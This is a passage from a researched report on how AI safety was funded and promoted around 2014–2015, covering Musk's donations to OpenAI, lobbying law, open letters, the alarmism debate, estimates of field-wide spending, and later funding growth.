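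None of these records shows a payment in the three weeks between the launch and the end of 2015. The ruling dates Musk's donations to 2016 and later. OpenAI's net assets at the end of 2016 were $2,569,398, the same as its surplus for that year, so it carried nothing over from 2015. Someone may have paid a legal bill that December, and if the first return also covered those weeks, the 2016 total could include a small early gift. The $1 billion pledge therefore adds zero or very nearly zero to the money paid before 1 January 2016.

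### How much OpenAI depended on Musk

Musk gave 29 per cent of all contributions through 2021, but his share was much larger at the start. The table below is in millions of dollars. The split of his rent payments between the two periods is approximate, and the figures are based on the assumption that OpenAI's contributions include everything he paid through YC.org.

| Period | All contributions | From Musk | From everyone else |
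|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | 47.0 | 28 | 19 |
| 2018–2021 | 86.2 | 10 | 76 |
| Total | 133.2 | 38 | 95 |

Musk provided about 60 per cent of OpenAI's donations in the first two years and about 12 per cent afterwards. Other donors more than replaced his contributions. In 2018, the first full year without his quarterly gifts, OpenAI raised more than in any other year.

Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions, partly because of the share of early funding Musk had given before leaving in 2018. The judge found that Wazzan had explained the estimate adequately, but stressed that the issue was not whether she agreed with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Estimating how much of OpenAI's later value came from Musk's donations is far more speculative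 than measuring his share of them, which is fairly easy, and the estimate does not show how much he gave.

### Why the figures for Musk differ

In March 2023 Musk tweeted that he had donated "~$100M" to OpenAI, as Fortune (2023) reported. The tax returns rule this out, because OpenAI received $47 million from all its donors in 2016 and 2017, and after that Musk paid only the rent. Even the $60 million that his foundation gave to the three intermediaries would not get him to $100 million.

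A year later OpenAI said that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Taking the second figure from the total in the tax returns gives a slightly tighter limit:

$133.2 million − $90 million = $43.2 million

If OpenAI's two figures cover the same gifts as its returns, Musk must have given less than this. The $38 million in the ruling is below that limit. So is the $40 million reported by The Republic, which may be rounded and excludes four Tesla cars that Musk also gave. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* gives $44 million, which is slightly above the limit. The cars cannot explain the $6 million difference between this figure and the ruling's, since each would have to be worth $1.5 million. OpenAI gave the cars as bonuses to four employees Musk had named.

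The $38 million figure has the best support, because the judge could treat it as undisputed even though Musk had reason to argue for a higher number and OpenAI for a lower one.

### The other eight funders

Most of the remaining $95 million is hard to attribute. The versions of OpenAI's tax returns on ProPublica do not name donors, and the passage after the $133.2 million total is redacted in the public copy of OpenAI's 2025 motion. OpenAI's posts about Musk do not give an amount for any of the other eight.

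According to OpenAI, Hoffman covered salaries and running costs when Musk withheld his money in 2017. OpenAI did not say how much Hoffman gave or for how long. Its expenses that year averaged $7.2 million a quarter, more than Musk's quarterly gift, so even a few months of support could have cost Hoffman several million dollars.

YC Research passed at least some of Musk's money to OpenAI, and it is not clear whether it added any of its own. AWS and Infosys may have given services rather than cash. Microsoft, which was not part of the pledge, sold OpenAI computing power at a discount in 2016 in exchange for being named as a sponsor. Such a discount saves a laboratory money but may never appear as a contribution on a tax return.

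The remaining pledgers, Altman, Brockman, Livingston and Thiel, have no recorded payments. This is weak evidence that they gave nothing, since neither they nor OpenAI had to disclose their gifts. Timelines Wiki suggests that Thiel stopped donating in this field in 2015, which would rule out later payments to OpenAI, but it may not have counted OpenAI as part of the field.

Some of the $95 million also came from donors outside the original nine, including Open Philanthropy, whose executive director, Karnofsky, was on OpenAI's board by 2017. The nine funders therefore paid less than $133.2 million in total, and less than 13 per cent of the pledge.

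In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary in return for rights to as much as $20 billion of the profits. This investment does not count towards the $1 billion pledged in 2015, because Microsoft had pledged nothing then.

### The verdict of May 2026

The jury ruled against Musk in May 2026 because he had brought his claims too late. Under California law, he had three years to sue for fraud from the time he discovered it or should have discovered it. Since he sued in August 2024, a fraud claim would be on time only if that date was no earlier than August 2021.

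OpenAI relied on Musk's testimony that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". It also pointed out that Altman had sent Musk the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how much it was moving out of the nonprofit, so he did not learn the full extent until 2023.

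Because the verdict depended on whether Musk had sued in time, it did not settle whether his gifts came with a condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, or whether Altman and Brockman had deceived him. His claims also did not require the jury to decide whether he had broken his own promise to cover the rest of the $1 billion. The verdict does not affect the payment figures.

### How much of the money was for safety

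The founders agreed that safety "should be a first-class requirement" and that somebody other than Google should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the ruling published by FindLaw. On 20 November 2015 Altman emailed Musk a proposal that the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts refer to this rule. DeepMind's investors are not known to have asked for anything as specific. The email is not evidence, however, that the rule ever took effect.

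OpenAI's public documents emphasized safety less. The launch announcement did not use the word "safety", though it warned that human-level AI could badly damage society "if built or used incorrectly". The original certificate of incorporation gave the nonprofit's specific purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence".

The internal plans reveal more about what the money was to buy. In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a list of what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". It had to produce the best AI results every year, expand from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020, and secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage". The list did not include safety research. The closest thing to it in the email was a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed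 to fool an AI system. A progress report from the previous month covered computing power, the video game Dota 2, robotics, and systems that learn by competing with themselves.

OpenAI had to be good at building AI to serve as a counterweight to Google, and Musk pressed it to move quickly. In February 2016 he told Sutskever that DeepMind's chances of success were rising every year, and that OpenAI needed to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that talented researchers would take notice.

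All the money can be counted as safety funding only if a second well-funded laboratory did not make the competition faster and more dangerous, and the emails about beating Google make that hard to assume. The argument for counting it is that, as with DeepMind, the money backed unusually careful people. That argument is stronger for OpenAI, because its early donors were giving their money away to a nonprofit where safety researchers could study the most advanced systems.

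It seems better to count only the explicit safety work, which a small staff did in OpenAI's first years. Sutskever did not say in his email how many of the 55 people worked on safety. As a rough guide, if a tenth of them did, and they cost as much as their colleagues, they would account for about $2.9 million of the $28.7 million OpenAI spent in 2017. That would be well above MIRI's total spending in 2015, and would leave about $26 million for building more capable AI.

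## Lobbying, private meetings and open letters

Technology leaders also tried to persuade others that AI could be dangerous, which cost far less than funding a laboratory. In 2014 and 2015 Musk signed two open letters and warned the public and, by his own account, President Barack Obama. Hardly any of this was lobbying in the legal sense, so nobody had to report it.

### What US law counts as lobbying

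The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 applies to people paid by an employer or client to influence the federal government. They count as lobbyists only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 per cent of their time working for that client on lobbying over three months. A lobbying contact is a conversation with or message to a covered official about a law, a regulation, a federal policy or certain appointments. Covered officials include the president, members of Congress, their staff and the most senior people in federal agencies. Speeches, articles and other material meant for the public don't count as lobbying contacts.

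In 2015, an organisation with its own lobbyists had to register if it expected to spend more than $12,500 on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside lobbying firm had to if it expected more than $3,000 from one client. A person who met the president once, unpaid and on his own behalf, did not have to register, even if he was seeking a new law.

Charities also have to follow tax law, which defines lobbying more narrowly. For a charity, it means trying to influence legislation, either directly or by urging the public to do so. Asking an agency for a new regulation doesn't count. Lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, but the law gives no percentage. A charity can choose a clearer test instead. This allows it to spend 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of annual charitable spending on lobbying, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5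 per cent of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. If all of MIRI's $1,653,000 of expenses in 2015 counted, its limit under this test would have been

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + 0.05 × $153,000 = $232,650

or about 14 per cent of its spending. FLI's limit would have been about $235,000. At most a quarter of either sum could have gone on appeals to the public about legislation. Private foundations, such as Thiel's and Musk's, have no such allowance and face a tax on money they spend on lobbying.

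The House and Senate maintain public databases of lobbyists' reports. Charities must say on Form 990 whether they lobbied, and those that did give details in Schedule C. Without a search of these filings, the amount that technology leaders and their charities spent on lobbying for AI safety before 2016 is unknown, and it would be a mistake to count it as zero.

Finding no reported lobbying would not rule out unpaid conversations, paid work below the reporting thresholds, or advocacy aimed at researchers. A reported figure could also mislead, because a company gives one total for all its lobbying in a quarter and lists the subjects separately. If a car maker or a rocket company listed AI as a subject, its filing would not show how much it had spent on AI.

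### Musk's meeting with Obama

Musk's private meeting with Obama probably took place on 21 May 2015. The Obama Presidential Library's *Photographs and Video of Elon Musk (22-16594-F)* lists two White House visits, on 7 April 2014 and 21 May 2015, and a dinner there for scientific leaders on 23 March 2015. *Obama Library Releases Photos of Elon Musk With Former President* (2023) describes a one-on-one meeting in the Oval Office but does not date it. Another White House photograph shows Obama holding the 18–24 May 2015 issue of *Bloomberg Businessweek*, which had a childhood photograph of Musk on its cover. The issue date fits the second visit, and Musk testified that the meeting was in 2015. Fortune (2023) mentions another dinner, in San Francisco in February 2015, so he had several chances to talk to the president that year.

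The photographs show that Musk and Obama met, but only Musk and his lawyers have described the conversation. In April 2023 Musk tweeted that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama "not to promote Tesla or SpaceX, but to encourage AI regulation". The *Complaint* (2024) that Morgan Chu and colleagues filed for him in San Francisco says that he explained the dangers, argued for regulation and felt that Obama understood. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) in his later federal case, by Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen, says only that he "reached out" to Obama to discuss his concerns.

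At the trial in April 2026, Musk said, "I really just wanted to warn him about AI", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed the meeting was about AI safety.

The question was fair, since Musk was presenting himself to the jury as a long-standing advocate of safety. But he had told the story ten months before he first sued. The *Complaint* also quotes a message from April 2015, about a month before the visit, in which he defended regulating AI. It is quite believable that he raised the subject with Obama, though it is less clear whether he asked for anything specific.

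No regulation followed, as both complaints acknowledge. According to Timelines Wiki, Obama's administration made some effort to understand AI safety in 2016, but the wiki does not connect this with Musk's visit.

### The letter Altman held back

In March 2015 Altman suggested an open letter to the US government about regulating AI, and he and Musk began asking influential people in technology to sign it. By April Hassabis had heard from several people that Musk was drafting a letter to the president, and he wrote to Musk about it. Five days later Hassabis announced the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. According to the *Complaint*, Musk concluded after the meeting that the board was a façade to slow regulation.

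On 24 June Altman proposed delaying the letter asking for AI regulation until their new laboratory to build AI was under way. He also offered to leave Musk's name off the letter. Musk answered "Agree on all", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

The *Complaint* claims that the letter came out on 28 October 2015 with more than 11,000 signatures, including those of Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. This is probably a mistake, because OpenAI launched six weeks after that date and Altman had wanted the launch to come before the letter. The names also fit FLI's open letters much better. The *Second Amended Complaint* repeats the story of the draft but not the claim that anyone published it.

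### The briefing at the United Nations

On 7 October 2015 Tegmark and Bostrom spoke about AI at the UN's headquarters in New York. Georgia's mission to the UN organised the event with the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). The event was mainly about how countries should plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) counts 130 participants from more than 65 countries.

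Tegmark's talk on AI began nearly two hours into the video of the UN meeting, and Bostrom's began 20 minutes later, by the timings in Tegmark's *AI safety at the United Nations* (2015). Bostrom told the delegates that human activity, and above all future technology, was a far bigger threat over the next century than natural disasters, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015). UNICRI worried more narrowly that terrorists might use autonomous machines to deliver the weapons discussed in the rest of the meeting.

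The Future of Humanity Institute said the briefing was meant to make delegates more aware of what AI could do and might soon do. In their accounts, the organisers mention no request for a treaty or a law and don't say who paid. The European Union funded a wider programme on the same threats, but it may not have paid for this meeting. Both speakers' organisations benefited from Musk's FLI gift that year, though he had no known part in the event.

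UNICRI later created a Centre on AI and Robotics, which UNICRI (2016) said would give policymakers better information so that any policies would be balanced. International Business Times' *Robots and artificial intelligence could destabilise the world, warns UN research institute* reported that the centre, the UN's first on the subject, was about to open in The Hague. Tegmark and Bostrom may have encouraged the idea, but UNICRI already had a programme on AI and security when they spoke.

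### Puerto Rico and the letter on research priorities

From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for people who were building AI. It invited researchers from universities and companies, along with some specialists in economics, law and ethics. The aim was to agree on research that would help make AI beneficial. FLI kept journalists out so that everyone could talk freely, including researchers who would have been embarrassed to worry about superintelligence in public.

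FLI's tax returns do not identify the donors who paid for the conference, but its accounts put an upper limit on the cost. FLI spent $22,410 in all of 2014 and about $320,000 in 2015, excluding research grants. Unless somebody else paid hotels or airlines directly, the conference cost less than about $340,000, and probably much less, since FLI had other expenses in those years.

The open letter, which was short and mild, came out about a week later. It said that AI had great potential benefits, recommended more research on making it robust and beneficial, and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not ask governments to regulate AI or researchers to slow down. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote a longer accompanying document that set out research questions on employment, law, software verification, security and control.

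Gizmodo Australia nevertheless described the letter as a warning that AI might escape human control and become an apocalyptic threat. Some signatories believed this, but the letter was written so that researchers who doubted this could sign too. Getting the same people to endorse Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would have been much harder.

Of the efforts at persuasion in these two years, the conference and its letter had the clearest results. Musk pledged $10 million within days, and an NSF official contacted Russell partly because of the letter.

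### Warnings to the public

Musk's warnings to the public were far more alarming than the letter. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and recommended Bostrom's book. That October, at a symposium held by MIT's aeronautics department, he called AI probably the biggest existential threat and said that "we are summoning the demon". He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour some national or international regulatory oversight. He did not have to pay to publicise these views, because newspapers reported them for free.

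He was also persistent in private. According to Axios, he said at the 2026 trial that he had talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone" and that his brother had called it "a buzzkill".

In July 2015 FLI organised a second open letter and presented it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter called for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. The signatories included Musk, Hawking, Wozniak, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They feared an arms race in cheap weapons that would spread to terrorists and dictators. This risk was different from losing control of a superintelligence, because an autonomous weapon can be dangerous while doing exactly what its owner wants. Money or effort spent on it counts as AI safety only in the broad sense that FLI used for its grants.

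Blum called the July letter "a political tactic to lobby the UN" in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*. It was lobbying in the everyday sense, but not under US law, which doesn't count a public letter as a lobbying contact or foreign delegates as covered officials. UN delegates had already met that year to consider limits on autonomous weapons, and no ban followed the letter in 2015.

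### Who gave money and who lent a name

Famous supporters made AI safety look better funded than it was. The table lists money given for AI safety before 2016 separately from non-financial support, whether public or private.

| Person | Money before 2016 | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $10 million pledge to FLI, partly paid by the end of 2015 | Spoke in public, signed both letters, met Obama |
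| Jaan Tallinn | Gifts to MIRI, FHI and CSER | Co-founded CSER and FLI |
| Sam Altman | Part of the OpenAI pledge, with no recorded payment | Wrote about the risk and drafted a letter on regulation |
| Stephen Hawking | None known | Spoke in public, signed both letters |
| Bill Gates | None known | Spoke in public |
| Steve Wozniak | None known | Signed the July letter |

Gates is the person readers are most likely to mistake for a funder, because he was already one of the world's largest philanthropists. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2015, he wrote that he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were not concerned. Gizmodo Australia also lists him as a signatory of FLI's first letter, but this needs checking against the letter's own list, and signing would not show that he gave money. Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI could end the human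 race, and newspapers mentioned him alongside Musk for years afterwards, but there is no sign that he paid for any of the work.

### The charge of alarmism

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the best-known researcher to object. In March 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet landed. He argued that nobody knew enough about such distant technology to do useful work on the problem, though he did not rule out that it could arise. He also said that talk of killer robots distracted people from nearer problems, especially the jobs that machines might take.

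The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a more political argument. Each year it held a public vote for the "Luddite Award", named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms. ITIF (2015) nominated ten candidates on 21 December, including "alarmists" who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse". It listed the campaign against killer robots separately. Blum missed this distinction when he wrote that Musk and Hawking were in the "alarmists" category for signing the July letter.

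The alarmists won with 27 per cent of the vote, according to ITIF (2016). The result is a poor measure of public opinion, since ITIF chose the candidates and anyone could vote. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, thought fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away, if it ever came. He argued that, in the meantime, frightening stories would make the public and policymakers less willing to support AI research, and that the remaining money might go to controlling AI instead of developing it. People would then, in his view, lose the higher productivity and wages that AI could bring. He also defended autonomous weapons, arguing that they would put fewer soldiers at risk and might kill fewer civilians if programmed to attack only known combatants.

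Atkinson conceded that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research, including research to make AI safe. He mostly objected to remarks like the one about the demon, which he said "takes us two steps back".

Supporters of the letters had several answers. Gizmodo Australia pointed out that ITIF had ignored OpenAI, which Musk had helped to launch ten days before the nominations, and argued that the billions going into AI research showed Atkinson's fears about funding were overstated. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* rejected the awards' premise that it is always a mistake to oppose an innovation.

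Altman wrote in February 2015, before ITIF argued that superhuman AI was far off, that dismissing it as impossible or very distant was "sloppy, dangerous thinking". This is a good answer only if useful research was possible at the time, which Ng doubted. FLI's grants tested this, and some paid for technical work that other researchers could use, such as the paper on interrupting a learning system.

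Musk had also privately answered the claim that warnings would hold back AI. In April 2015 he told Hassabis that regulation, if done well, "may very well accelerate AI in the long term". Without it, he argued, an AI might cause great harm, and the public would then demand a ban on the research. FLI's July letter similarly warned that autonomous weapons might turn the public against AI and cause people to lose its benefits. Atkinson also feared a backlash, but he expected it to come from the warnings rather than from an accident.

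ITIF's fear about funding did not match events in 2015, when OpenAI's backers promised $1 billion to a laboratory that would build AI and FLI's grants were tiny by comparison. The charge of alarmism is more convincing against Musk's remarks than against the January letter, which stressed the benefits of AI and did not predict a catastrophe.

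## What the whole field spent, and how that compares

Farquhar's February 2017 estimate for AI Impacts is the most detailed attempt to add up what the whole field spent. He put the totals at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. These figures are rough, and about a fifth of the 2015 total is based on conversations about how a few researchers spent their time.

### How Farquhar counted

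Farquhar estimated spending by people who saw themselves as working on AI safety. He included projects self-described as aimed at existential risk from superintelligence, and projects that people in the field pointed out to him. For organisations that also did other work, he estimated the relevant share from their projects. He left out near-term AI policy, and research on verification, auditing or transparency by people who had other reasons for doing it. Some of that research probably made AI safer, so his estimate is a better measure of what this community spent than of all spending on useful work.

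He counted money in the year the work took place, which moves almost all of FLI's 2015 grants into later years. He also tried to count regranted money only once. For example, he listed the joint Oxford–Cambridge strategy centre, which FLI funded, only as an FHI project.

Companies don't publish budgets for safety research, so he asked some of their researchers, and people outside the companies, how much time each researcher spent on it. He counted a full-time researcher as $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing power, so someone who spent half the year on safety added $150,000.

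### Rebuilding the totals

The entries behind the first two totals are few enough to list, in millions of dollars.

| Organisation | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| FHI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Oxford–Cambridge centre | 0 | 0.13 |
| DeepMind | 0 | 0.40 |
| Google Brain | 0 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 |

MIRI's entries match the expenses on its tax returns and make up at least half of the total in both years. The FHI entry comes from a conversation and is probably a little high, because FHI was also spending money on insurance research.

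Spending rose by $1.53 million in 2015. MIRI accounts for $700,000, the three company laboratories for another $700,000, and the Oxford–Cambridge centre for the rest. So almost half of the growth depends on Farquhar's guesses about company researchers.

Very little of Musk's $10 million appears in the total. It helped to pay for only one entry, the centre's $130,000, which is 4 per cent of the total and may include money from Open Philanthropy. That entry doesn't quite fit Farquhar's assumption that FLI's grant winners spent nothing in 2015.

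### The weak entries

The OpenAI figure for 2015 is almost certainly wrong, and zero is a better entry. OpenAI announced its launch on 11 December. To spend $150,000 on safety by the end of the year, at Farquhar's rate, it would have needed nearly nine people working only on safety for those three weeks. Its accounts also show no money carried over from 2015.

The other two company figures are possible, but small changes in the assumptions would alter them a lot. At about $300,000 per researcher, DeepMind's $400,000 represents one and a third full-time researchers, and Google Brain's $150,000 represents half of one. If Farquhar missed one full-time researcher, the field's total would rise by 9 per cent. His rate may also be too low, since OpenAI paid Goodfellow more than $800,000 in 2016, though few researchers were so sought after. At $600,000 per researcher, the two Google laboratories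 would have spent $1.1 million instead of $550,000.

Farquhar's total for 2015 leaves out the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit with close ties to MIRI that runs workshops on how to reason well. He reports that CFAR spent $920,000 that year, more than he lists for FHI. But he assumed $1 million for CFAR when he broke down his 2017 forecast, so some of the apparent growth between those years comes from a change in what he counted. Under the definition used here, most of CFAR's money would not count, because a workshop on reasoning is not explicitly aimed at preventing harm from AI. There is still a case for including it, because people in the field valued the training.

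FLI spent about $320,000 in 2015 on things other than research grants, including the Puerto Rico conference. Farquhar's total also excludes this spending and has no entry for CSER, whose budget is unknown.

The next table gives two other counts of 2015 spending, in millions of dollars. The narrow count covers only research outside companies. The wide count keeps the two Google laboratories, drops OpenAI, and adds CFAR and FLI's own costs.

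| Entry | Farquhar | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| FHI and the Oxford–Cambridge centre | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| DeepMind and Google Brain | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| OpenAI | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| CFAR | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| FLI's own costs | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Total | 3.28 | 2.58 | 4.37 |

The wide count without CFAR comes to $3.45 million and best fits the definition used here. Farquhar's total is close to it, partly because his errors cancel out. When grants are counted matters more than any of these choices. Counting FLI's research grants when FLI paid them would move about $2.5 million from later years into 2015.

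Spending doubled again in 2016, when Farquhar found more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes. He warned that the rise in spending overstated the growth in work, because several researchers had left MIRI, FHI or FLI for DeepMind and OpenAI. By his method, a researcher who moved from a poorly funded nonprofit to OpenAI could count as about ten times as much spending without doing any more research.

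### AI safety and the rest of AI in 2015

The National Science Foundation spent $194.6 million on information and intelligent systems in its 2015 financial year, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. That is 59 times Farquhar's total for AI safety. But the money covered three programmes, and only one, Robust Intelligence, is plainly about AI. If the three received equal shares, Robust Intelligence had about $65 million.

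Private investment was far larger. The research firm CB Insights counted about $5 billion of investment in AI start-ups in 2016, up about 60 per cent on the year before, which implies

$5 billion / 1.6 ≈ $3.1 billion

in 2015. AI Impacts had not checked these data, and they include companies that merely applied AI to subjects such as advertising or healthcare. They also leave out what Google, Facebook and other large companies spent on their own laboratories.

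| Spending in 2015 | Amount | Multiple of AI safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, Farquhar's estimate | $3.28 million | 1 |
| NSF, Robust Intelligence, if it received a third | $65 million | 20 |
| DeepMind's payroll and related costs | about $68 million | 21 |
| NSF, all information and intelligent systems | $194.6 million | 59 |
| Investment in AI start-ups | about $3.1 billion | about 950 |

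The DeepMind row is probably the most informative, because it covers one laboratory with a clear purpose. That year, DeepMind spent about $20 on staff for every dollar spent explicitly on AI safety worldwide.

### AI safety funding since then

Funders gave about $554 million for AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, based on adding up the rows in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list for people who want grants or work as grantmakers. Many of the list's figures are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because some funders give to others.

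Other sources suggest that the 2025 total is about the right size. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. This implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, so the 2025 total may be low. The list includes only Coefficient Giving's public grants.

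Funding grew roughly 60-fold in ten years, from about $9 million in 2015 to $554 million. The 2015 figure is a rough total on the same basis as the recent one, and includes the $6.7 million on FLI's list of awards, $1.6 million in donations to MIRI and about $800,000 for FHI. Comparing the $554 million with Farquhar's figure of $3.28 million would misleadingly suggest 170-fold growth, because Farquhar counted spending and included companies, whereas the recent figure counts grants and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

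Two of the early donors are still among the largest. Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz and Tuna mainly fund, provided $400 million of the 2025 total. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which allocated $34.3 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The AI portion is about nine times what the whole field spent in 2015. The fund expects to distribute $63.6 million in 2026 from its main round alone, with Moskovitz as a second donor, so the list's $30 million figure for that year is out of date.

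*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to one nonprofit research organisation worth about nine times Farquhar's total for the whole field's 2015 spending, though these are pledges and may cover several years.

The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that began with the $1 billion pledge. It gave away only $7.6 million in 2024 and planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). As with the original pledge, the $1 billion overstates the safety budget, because it also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes. The list of funders includes only an assumed $250 million for AI safety.

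Spending on AI itself has also grown greatly. Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that "hundreds of billions of dollars" were going into making AI more capable. If that means at least $200 billion a year, it was still more than 360 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025.

### Whether sums this small could steer a field

In 2024 the journal First Monday published a special issue on AI and power. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, thought that money limited what computer scientists could publish. They wrote in their introduction that mainstream publications seemed "constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Two papers in the issue are directly relevant to the early donors.

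Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups share an interest in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that the far future matters a great deal morally. They examine four ways the community recruits people and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they can influence how others think about AI.

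The evidence comes mostly from close observation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the work an ethnography and highlights the community's dense networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Such evidence can show how a student who joins a reading group ends up working at an AI company. It is much less useful for showing how much of this was due to money, since friendship and persuasive arguments can lead to the same career.

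The donations that Ahmed and colleagues emphasise also came later. Their study says that money from Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, helped to bring these ideas into the mainstream in 2022. By then the organisations that Thiel and Tallinn had supported were more than a decade old. The early gifts may have made the later growth possible, but Bankman-Fried's money, the study's main example of large-scale funding, isn't evidence that they did.

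Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that companies' goal of building artificial general intelligence comes from a group of related ideologies with roots in eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for these ideologies, which include transhumanism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their paper, presented on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, draws on the history of these ideas and a table of people's affiliations. Globaïa, which adapted the table, adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with them holds every view.

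The early history partly supports this argument. The Singularity Institute set out to build a superhuman AI, and DeepMind's founders met Thiel through it. But a shared affiliation doesn't show that a gift changed anyone's mind, and people on the same list can want opposite things. Thiel stopped funding MIRI and later called its supporters Luddites because he thought they wanted to hold AI back. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is useful at all.

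#### Who persuaded whom

The simplest reply to both papers is that people worried about AI before donors funded work on it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out. Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* almost five years before Thiel's first matching gift. At Oxford, it was Bostrom who persuaded the donor. A veteran of FHI told Ough that Martin was "blown away" by him.

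Donors also sometimes influenced academics. Price took existential risk seriously because Tallinn did, and Tallinn's reputation seems to have mattered more to him than Tallinn's money.

This reply answers the claim that donors bought people's opinions, but a donor can steer a field without changing anybody's mind. Suppose ten researchers have ten different worries about AI, and a donor pays the two whose worries he shares. Five years later all ten still believe what they did at the start, but those two have published papers, trained students and organised conferences, while most of the others have found different jobs.

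Small sums could have this effect because hardly anyone else was funding the field. Two organisations did almost all the work in 2014. McCaleb's gift of $500,000 to MIRI around the start of that year equalled 29 per cent of the field's spending for the year. The same sum was about a quarter of one per cent of what the NSF spent on information and intelligent systems in 2015.

FHI's researchers took on less relevant topics when they couldn't find private money for the ones they cared about most. If a reinsurance company's grant could move part of FHI towards insurance, private gifts probably also influenced what people there or at MIRI studied.

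Ideas that started at these two organisations also reached mainstream research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the field's course as heavily influenced by effective altruism, and connects Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda. For example, it links Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips to the agenda's problem of "negative side effects", the damage an AI might do while pursuing a harmless goal. This is good evidence that the ideas spread, but it doesn't establish how far they would have spread without donors.

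#### What the grant contest shows

FLI's contest is the best evidence against the charge that donors picked their friends, because outside experts reviewed the proposals and universities won most of the money. Farquhar found that technical research at universities was very diverse by 2016, but that most of its funding came through FLI.

The second part of his finding makes the first a weaker defence. Reviewers choose the best answers in a contest, but the organiser chooses the question and the donor decides whether to hold the contest. An applicant who thought the urgent problem was biased software in courts or hiring would have had to present work on it as a way of making AI more robust or beneficial.

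The closest thing to a test of what the money changed is a low-confidence 2017 review by Open Philanthropy, which had helped fund the grants it was judging. The review suggests that the grant contest changed what some researchers worked on but made less difference to effective altruists, who would quite likely have done similar work anyway.

The field later became rather closed, as critics say. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths. But private money didn't have to lead to this. FLI spent most of its money in 2015 on academics, many of whom had no previous connection to the subject.

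#### Influence beyond AI safety

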